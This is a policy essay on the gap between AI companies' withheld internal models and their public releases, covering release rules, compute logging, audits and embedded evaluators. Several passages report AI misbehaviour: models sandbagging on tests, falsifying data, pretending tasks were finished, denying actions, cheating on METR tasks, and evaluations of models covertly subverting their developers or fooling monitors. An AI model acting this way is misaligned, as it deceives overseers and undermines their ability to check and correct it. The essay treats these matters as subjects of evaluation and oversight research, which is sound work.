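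The slowdown itself has the opposite effect. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slowing American development in general would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil or steal. A rule that also forces a release loses some of this advantage, because it exposes models that the company would otherwise have kept private. It adds no such exposure for a model that the company was going to sell anyway.

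A government could avoid the problem by delaying public and internal use together. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call this a "uniform" lag, unlike one that applies only to internal use. It would deny the public, as well as rivals, an early look at the model, which defeats much of Patel's purpose.

How much a copied model would help China also depends on computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. On this view, the US could go more slowly and still keep its lead. A copied model would also be less alarming, since a rival with fewer chips can run fewer copies of it. Brinton likewise thinks the US could require models to be released before they are used to build the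 next ones and still stay ahead.

### Releasing a crippled version

A company could start the clock while giving the public far less access to the model's capabilities than its staff had. It could release a small derivative under the same name, sell the full model at an absurdly high price, limit each customer to a few questions a day, or offer only the lowest effort setting.

Patel counts Fable as a release of Mythos even though Fable's classifiers block some subjects. That seems reasonable, because the two match closely on most other tasks, but it means the rule can't simply ban restricted versions. A law might require the public version to use the same weights as the internal one and to perform about as well outside a short list of blocked subjects. It would also need to cover price and usage limits. People would argue over which subjects to block, because a block on "AI research" could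 easily grow to include much ordinary programming.

An auditor could check a model's weights with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests using hashes for an internal waiting period. The company would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. To check compliance with Patel's rule, the auditor could compare the checkpoint's hash with that of the model on sale.

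Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't distinguish a small change to a model from a large one. A company could release an early checkpoint, keep training it for the next 90 days, and then claim that the much stronger result was the same model. Under annawang's proposal, once any checkpoint in a family of models is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, the whole family has to wait too. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

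Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but it is harder to check the other part of Patel's rule, the ban on using the model for research before its release. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could evade almost any such ban by doing the banned research on computers that nobody monitors. To detect this, auditors would need an account of all the company's computing power.

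Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a logging system that would let an auditor look for AI research jobs started by a model that hadn't been released. The company would log every job on its machines. Each time someone used a model internally, it would also record who they were, which model they used, when, and what AI research jobs the model started. Some jobs would be hard to classify, since safety work can also make models more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, which is stricter than Anthropic's exemption for safety research. They don't think basic logs would be reliable if a company were determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with a million equally powerful chips, that could still leave the work of 60,000 chips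 in doubt.

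## The case for keeping the model sealed but letting outsiders inspect it

Nobody can rebuild a model from a description of it. Stealing one requires its weights, and distilling one requires a great many of its answers. Test scores, failure rates and a short account of how a company uses and guards the model provide neither. Supporters of outside inspection therefore think a company can withhold its strongest model and still inform outsiders about it. Their approach also avoids the main drawback of Patel's rule, which is that it would give rivals a model to copy.

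Delaney and Acharya consider hidden models America's greatest technological advantage, but also an overlooked weakness because the public, policymakers and auditors can't see the dangers. They want more oversight of these models and better protection from rival companies, hackers and hostile states. According to a summary by Charnock and colleagues, they propose that companies report regularly on their internal models and that third-party evaluators or oversight bodies examine the models.

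### What a company could report

For each of their four categories (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance), Charnock and colleagues weigh what outsiders would learn against what the company would give away.

One of Charnock and colleagues' capability items is the share of a company's inference (the computing work of running models) that goes to its internally deployed models. If this share rose from 20% to 60% in a few months, outsiders could infer that the company is handing more of its research to AI, and that its internal models may be performing better because they have more computing time. A competitor could infer the same and rush to automate its own research. Charnock and colleagues would publish only a simplified figure and give the details to regulators, or to third parties who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

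Benchmark scores reveal less. Companies would report how their internal models do on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research engineering and programming, after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A thief would learn little from the scores except that the model is worth stealing. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the best models may already be close to full marks on these tests, and if the withheld and public models both score 95%, the test can't show how much their abilities differ. Companies would therefore also have to describe in broad terms where an internal model is far ahead of the public ones, for example in hacking.

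Usage matters because the same model is a much bigger risk when it runs a training pipeline than when it suggests lines of code. A company could report how long its models typically work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. If there are 10,000 changes a month and people review 90% of them, 1,000 go in without review, and a flaw in any of those could affect later models. A rival would be more interested in where in the pipeline the models work, since that might reveal a new method. Charnock and colleagues would keep that information out of public reports.

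Companies already publish a little of this information. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average.

Some usage reports would be embarrassing. A company that admits its models work for days with little supervision may attract regulators' attention. Charnock and colleagues concede that publishing only summaries can't fully remove this risk, but they think it is in a company's interest to find such problems early. That is probably true in the long run, but a company that expects bad headlines has a good short-term reason to be vague, so voluntary reports will tend to be least informative where outsiders most need them.

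Safety mitigations are the most delicate category to disclose. A company tells outsiders much more by reporting whether staff have deliberately tried to make a model fool the monitors, and how often they succeeded, than by saying only that it monitors its internal models. But a detailed answer would also help an intruder or a misaligned model by listing what the monitors miss. A public account of the monitoring could even end up in the training data of the next model it is meant to monitor.

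Outside testers can look for these weaknesses without publishing them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks, among other flaws, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. The public can benefit from knowing that testers found flaws and whether the company fixed them, but it doesn't need instructions for exploiting them.

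Governance covers the rules for people who work with the model. Charnock and colleagues want to know which uses a company forbids, such as letting a model change its own weights, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly. They also ask roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, which could help an outsider judge how easily an insider could misuse the model. A list of teams and job titles would show a spy whom to bribe, but the number alone would be of little help.

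Some of these items overlap with what companies must already report by law. Even a complete set would contain only the company's own statements. Publishing them gives people a record to check later claims against, but readers still can't tell whether experts reviewed 90% of the changes.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify a company's safety and security claims using secure access to information the company doesn't publish. The auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment.

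Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes progressively less for granted, and at AAL-4 can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

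To check the claim about human review, for example, an auditor at the lowest level might read the company's description of its review process and question the staff who run it. An auditor with access to the records could draw 300 changes at random. If the claim is true, people should have reviewed roughly 260 to 280 of them. But the sample can't reveal changes that the company left out of the records. To rule those out, the auditor would have to establish that the records are complete and that no other computers are doing the same work, which is much harder.

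Until AAL-4 is possible, auditors can check a great deal about the models a company shows them, but they can't be sure the company hasn't hidden a stronger one.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. An audit of a model in training might lapse within days. They would therefore combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a serious incident or a major change.

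Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen applies here as well, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest preventing this with standard contract terms, compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They regard the question of who pays as urgent but unresolved. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which are obvious candidates to do the auditing it recommends. Their case for more auditing therefore deserves close scrutiny, though they also know better than most what companies refuse to show.

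### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, a more ambitious step than a periodic audit. Anthropic pledged first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September. AI agents built by OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, and details of the hack had recently become public.

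Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason to put evaluators inside AI companies: testing only the finished model, shortly before release, comes too late for faults that arise earlier. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An outsider who can only send prompts can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model, or how staff respond to alerts.

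Apollo Research supported the commitments, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the evaluators' findings when making decisions.

OpenAI's first agreements came two months after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors and includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

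| Assessor | What it is to examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later the monitoring systems |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training runs |

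These arrangements differ in how independent they are. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the chosen training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion.

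Mowshowitz considers all four good choices and credits OpenAI for doing this voluntarily. But he says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its commitments under a different agreement, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be backing away from the pledge.

### Apollo's pilot at OpenAI

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six was to work within OpenAI for four months. Their subject is subversion, which here means a model trying to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. The pilot has four areas of study, which correspond to four claims that Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says a developer must be able to make with confidence:

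1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke the model, don't bring it out.
3. The model has never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. If the model were reasoning about subversion, the developer would detect it.

The third claim is only as strong as the fourth, because an absence of recorded attempts during internal deployment could mean that the model made none or that the monitors missed them. The second has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until it is over. Examining training helps with this, since evaluators can check which behaviour earned high scores whether or not the model was hiding anything. Apollo had some reason to expect problems in training. Its earlier work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over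 what the user asked for.

For the first stage, OpenAI said it would give Apollo selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors had flagged. Apollo would also have computing power for its own experiments and could talk to researchers. This is far more access than outside testers usually get.

Assessors still get much less access than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a list of staff whom OpenAI has pre-approved to talk to Apollo. If anyone else at the company approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none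 could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She values conversations with employees because "they tell you what you're missing". Assessors who see only the documents they request could miss problems they didn't know to ask about.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. A company has legitimate reasons to control these conversations, since an employee might casually reveal a valuable training method. But employees with the most worrying things to say may be especially reluctant to speak once their employer has joined the discussion.

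OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers over accusations that they shared information with METR. A company that couldn't punish leaks would struggle to keep anything sealed. But whatever the merits of this case, the dismissals could make other employees cautious about talking to evaluators, particularly if they aren't sure what counts as a leak. Clear written rules on what staff may say would protect both the company and its staff.

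### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on testing, internal deployment and detectability. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

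The rule for information from employees is stricter. Apollo can publish something based on a conversation only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" under the agreement).

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the monitor's logs, it can check them and report what it finds. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. Readers would know that something was missing, but not what. The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer might be wrong, but it leaves the company in control of facts that only its staff can supply.

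Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. It complained publicly within three weeks. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 4 December 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

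The published plan partly supports Apollo's complaint. OpenAI had divided the work into two stages, so a narrow start wouldn't by itself break the agreement, but even the first stage was supposed to include several models, both public and unreleased. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could examine part of the first claim for one model and would learn almost nothing about internal deployment. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what access Apollo was given.

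The dispute is also a fair test of meta-transparency. It worked in that the public heard about the problem while OpenAI still had time to fix it, and readers of the final reports should be able to see that a narrow study doesn't establish that the model is safe. However, it couldn't get Apollo any more access.

### Inspecting a model that only the company uses

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms of access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce staff six weeks on site from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments.

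OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

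Transluce may publish results about released models, which other researchers can at least partly test for themselves, but it may not publish any about internal-only models, which nobody else can examine. If it found that an internal model deceived its testers twice as often as the public one, it could publish only the public model's results.

The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report. This is valuable if the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers, and it means that someone other than the staff who built the model will know what Transluce found. Without public inspection, though, governments, scientists and customers would still be judging the state of AI from the weaker models. Transluce could publish its results about an internal model after a delay of, for instance, three months, which could protect most of what OpenAI might reasonably want to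 keep secret. It could also give the results to a regulator immediately.

### Can an invited inspector publish bad news?

Evaluators invited in by AI companies have published some unwelcome findings. Apollo Research found evidence that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks and denied things it had done. Both companies continued to work with Apollo after these results. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, which NPR says raised concern about how close the leading companies were to recursive self-improvement. The assessment gave outsiders information about work inside the company that they couldn't have obtained by testing a public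 model.

These cases show that inspectors can embarrass the companies that invite them, but none was an especially hard test. Apollo also concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably couldn't cause catastrophic harm through scheming, and both companies released their models, so they could evidently accept the findings. Anthropic may not have minded METR's conclusion much, since its chief executive was already calling for limits on AI that builds AI. A harder test would be a finding, during a close race, that a company's best internal model was unsafe to use at all. The published record also omits anything evaluators couldn't find because a company refused them access.

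Outside evaluators can more easily avoid depending on a company for money than for access. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and office space. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. But OpenAI approves Transluce's people, decides what else they may see and will help decide the terms of the next assessment. An evaluator with no financial stake might still soften a finding to avoid losing access, perhaps out of a reasonable concern that a more compliant organisation would replace it.

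Karpf's bank supervisors don't have this problem, because a bank can't refuse to admit them. A law could give accredited evaluators the same right of entry and let a public body choose which of them to send. It could also require companies to hand over records on request and protect employees who answer questions honestly. The evaluators could still keep weights and training methods confidential, so the model would stay as sealed as it is under the voluntary pilots.

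## How large the gap is and how far outsiders can measure it

An evaluator with access to both withheld and public models can give them the same tests and compare the scores. Very few people have had that access. Everyone else has to estimate the gap from release dates, company announcements and the general speed of progress, and these estimates vary widely.

### How a lag becomes a gap

METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that an AI agent completes about half the time. If this horizon doubles every d months and the public gets each new ability L months after the company's staff, the horizon doubles L/d times during the lag, so the withheld model can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the public one can.

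A withheld model three months ahead of the public one can complete tasks about 1.35 times as long if the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) doubles every seven months, 1.7 times as long if it doubles every four, and 2.8 times as long if it doubles every two.

The right value of d, the doubling time, depends on which models and tasks METR counts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress has clearly sped up, but some of the measured speed-up comes from changes to the test. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored worse on the new set and recent ones scored better.

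Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, a withheld model three months ahead of public models could complete tasks about 1.6 times as long, or 1.5 to 1.8 times across the interval.

The gap in hours grows even if the lag and the doubling time stay the same. When the public model has a 12-hour horizon, the withheld one has a horizon of about 20 hours, a difference of about 8. Three doublings later, the public model's horizon is 96 hours and the withheld one's is about 157, a difference of roughly 60.

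### Measurements from inside the companies

METR compared withheld and public models in a report covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Metavert gives its main figures. The best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours, while METR judged that the companies' best internal models were probably at 16 hours or more. METR also estimated the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, at about an hour and a half for the public models and three to four hours for the internal ones.

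The formula also works in reverse, converting these gaps into lags. Going from 12 hours to 16 takes about 54 days at METR's current doubling time. Going from an hour and a half to three or four hours takes between 129 and 183 days. This assumes that the 80% horizon doubles at the same rate, and METR finds the two trends very similar. The internal models were therefore about two months ahead or four to six, depending on the reliability required. The first figure is probably too low, because METR reported the internal models' horizon only as "16 hours or more", and only five of its 228 tasks take a person that long.

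Both figures also have large margins of error. The 95% interval for the public models' 12-hour horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. At the current doubling time, progress from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 15 months, far longer than most estimates of the lag. The figures could therefore easily fail to show a real gap of a few months.

Cheating by models makes the gap even harder to measure. METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model often cheated on the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equivalent to about 19 months of progress. If one evaluator tested a withheld model and another tested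 a public one, and they treated cheating differently, they could find a large gap between equally capable models.

METR's regular figures can't show how large the gap is, because METR publishes a result only after the model is public. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable models and marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers only public models, and the rest of its title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

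Anthropic measures its models with AECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. METR staff worked at the company from August to October 2026 and could compare scores for released and unreleased models. They estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If that is right, a three-month lag between withheld and public models now hides as much progress as a lag of nearly six months used to.

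However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, or because its models are less tuned to these tests than its competitors' are. News coverage conveyed little of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

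Brinton used a chart from METR's assessment to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about 5 AECI points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Fable was off sale. This is probably the best public estimate of one company's gap over several months. But the chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so it misses any earlier period when only a small team had access. Points are also hard to translate into practical differences, such as what work the internal model could do that the public one couldn't.

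### Cases with dates

Another approach is to find abilities that a withheld model had first and see how long the public waited for them.

| Withheld model | When it had the ability | When a public model had it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early chat model, as capable as ChatGPT | May 2022 | End of November 2022 (OpenAI's ChatGPT) | 6 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2022 | 2023 (the same model) | 6 months |
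| OpenAI's model with a gold-medal score on the mathematics olympiad | Summer 2025 | By September 2026 at the latest (GPT-6 Astra) | At most about 14 months |
| Anthropic's early Mythos, general ability | Late February 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | About 3½ months |
| OpenAI's system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | None known by early December | Nearly 3 months so far |
| Anthropic's "research" Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | None known by early December | A few weeks so far |

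Outsiders can put only a loose upper limit on the gap in the olympiad case. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that the public would have to wait months for OpenAI's model. By the time GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, it had helped to solve open research problems, which are generally much harder than olympiad questions. A public model had therefore very probably reached olympiad level by then, and possibly much earlier.

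The last two cases involve two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. OpenAI solved it with an unreleased model, as Patel (2026) explains in *Noam Brown*, an interview with one of the company's researchers. A few weeks later, an unreleased OpenAI model produced hundreds of other mathematical results.

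A simple average of the completed lags would be too low, because it leaves out cases where the public is still waiting. If no public model can match the Navier–Stokes system until 2028, that case will have the longest lag in the table, but so far the wait has been less than three months.

The starting dates are also uncertain, so the true lags could be longer than those in the table. For Mythos, METR's chart shows roughly when most employees could use the model. For the mathematical results, outsiders know only when the company announced them, and the model may have had the ability for weeks or months by then.

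Outsiders will also struggle to tell when public models have caught up with withheld ones. Mathematicians can now read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so developers may include it in the training data of later models, and a public model that reproduces the proof in 2027 may have memorized it. To find out whether that model could have discovered the proof, outsiders would have to test it on other unsolved problems of about the same difficulty, and experts often disagree about how difficult an unsolved problem is.

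### Is the lag short or growing?

A company that releases its models promptly might need two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a newly trained one. At METR's current doubling time, this would create a modest gap. For an update, the withheld model could complete tasks 8% to 25% longer than the public model could, and for a new model, about 20% to 60% longer. Early Mythos, at about three and a half months, falls just outside the range for new models, and GPT-4 took six months, twice the upper end.

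In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, an interview with Lambert (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the Insights team at Epoch AI, doesn't put a number on the lag. He said he didn't think people at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything specific, hidden from outsiders, that should make them much more alarmed, though he added that he didn't have full information. He thought the public evidence was enough to take AI-accelerated research seriously, but not strong evidence that an explosive speed-up was six months away.

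Patel thinks the lag will grow, and most of the AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep more systems internal. Safety worries may delay releases, and Mills's sources also reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers.

Denain spoke in September, two months before Mills's report and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These events are evidence that the most advanced internal models were further ahead than he thought, at least in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about the lag before release, since an internal model can be far more capable than public ones and still be released within weeks.

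Both views can be partly right, because the lag changes over time. Suppose every OpenAI model reaches customers 30 days after staff get it. Customers are then 30 days behind on launch day, and the lag grows as staff move on to newer versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so customers would have been about 105 days behind on the day before GPT-6.2 came out. At METR's doubling time, and with steady progress inside the company, the tasks the withheld model could complete would have gone from 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as the public model's. Measuring the lag only on launch days would therefore give its smallest value.

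A pause in releases widens the gap. Suppose staff had Fable 5.2 for three and a half months before it went on sale on 9 November, as they did with early Mythos, and the next model doesn't come out until early February. Customers would by then be about six and a half months behind, and the withheld model could handle tasks nearly three times as long. Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run, which will reduce the gap somewhat.

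The completed cases so far don't show that lags are growing, but they suggest that an estimate of two to six weeks is far too short for a major new model. For 2026, a reasonable guess is three to four months between staff access and public release for a model that a company means to sell, and a much longer, possibly permanent, lag for abilities it considers dangerous.

### What companies choose to show

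In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR was allowed to read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. In it, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

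The public statement, "less than two", was accurate because the figure was 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

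Outside inspection reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason to withhold details, and readers at least know about the cuts. But they can't check the conclusions for themselves, and METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

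Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that makes Gemini, has given two accounts of its pace that are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an internal index of its models' capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

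Both statements could be true. If each year's improvements need 30% more work than the last, and AI makes researchers 30% more productive, then AI contributes a lot but progress continues at the same speed. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant only mild forms of recursive self-improvement, such as AI-written code.

Or something may have changed between October and late November. Argon's high score might have been the start of an acceleration rather than a result of extra computing power, and outsiders can't tell which from a single point above a trend line. They would need the index scores for Google's later internal models and the amount of computing power that went into each.

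The company also had reason to sound reassuring in the October report, which was about whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, and to sound impressive in the interview, which was partly about why new Gemini models were coming out faster. These incentives don't make either statement false, but they are a good reason to give more weight to the October report, which at least included numbers, than to a general remark in an interview.

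### How computing time confuses the comparison

An impressive result from a withheld model may be partly due to how much computing time the company spent producing it. A single model that thinks for longer eventually takes too long to answer, so OpenAI has many agents work in parallel. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher Patel interviewed about the Navier–Stokes result, said this is less efficient because no one agent has all the information, but works very well if done properly.

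The Navier–Stokes system's 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel calculates that a person thinking full-time would need about 4,000 years to produce that many. In *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) compares a 36-hour research run in an AI laboratory, which used 31 million tokens, with a $200-a-month subscription, which allows about 3 million in the same time. At the subscription's rate, the Navier–Stokes run would have taken about 178 years. Parekh estimates that the 36-hour run would cost about $1,250 at the highest list prices. At the same price per token, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost around $5 million.

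Almost no customer would spend that much on a problem that might not be solvable, so the fact that a public model hasn't produced such a result is poor evidence that it couldn't. To isolate the difference between the models, someone would have to test both on several problems new to both, with the same tools and the same number of agents and tokens. OpenAI could do this fairly easily, but outsiders would need a lot of money and would need OpenAI to disclose how the original system worked.

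The same effect can also hide a gap. With enough computing time, a weaker public model may match a stronger withheld model's ordinary score. Someone who saw only those two scores would conclude that the models were equally capable, when the withheld model might need a hundredth of the computing time and could do far more if given the same amount. A fair comparison needs scores at several levels of computing time.

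### Estimating the gap from outside

Outsiders can roughly estimate how large a model a company could train by multiplying the number of chips it has, their useful speed and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second perform about 8 × 10^26 in 90 days. But companies seldom say how many chips they assign to one run or how long it lasts. If an outsider's estimate of each could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true total could be anywhere from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27.

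Even an exact figure for a company's computing power would leave a large error in an estimate of its models' ability. Lorica notes that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. A projection from Anthropic's chips alone would have missed most of it. Computing power is more useful for ruling things out, since a company with very few chips is unlikely to have secretly trained the world's strongest model.

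Revenue shows how much customers value the models they can buy. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that Todd covers. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. For example, if two companies start with equal revenue and grow at constant rates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

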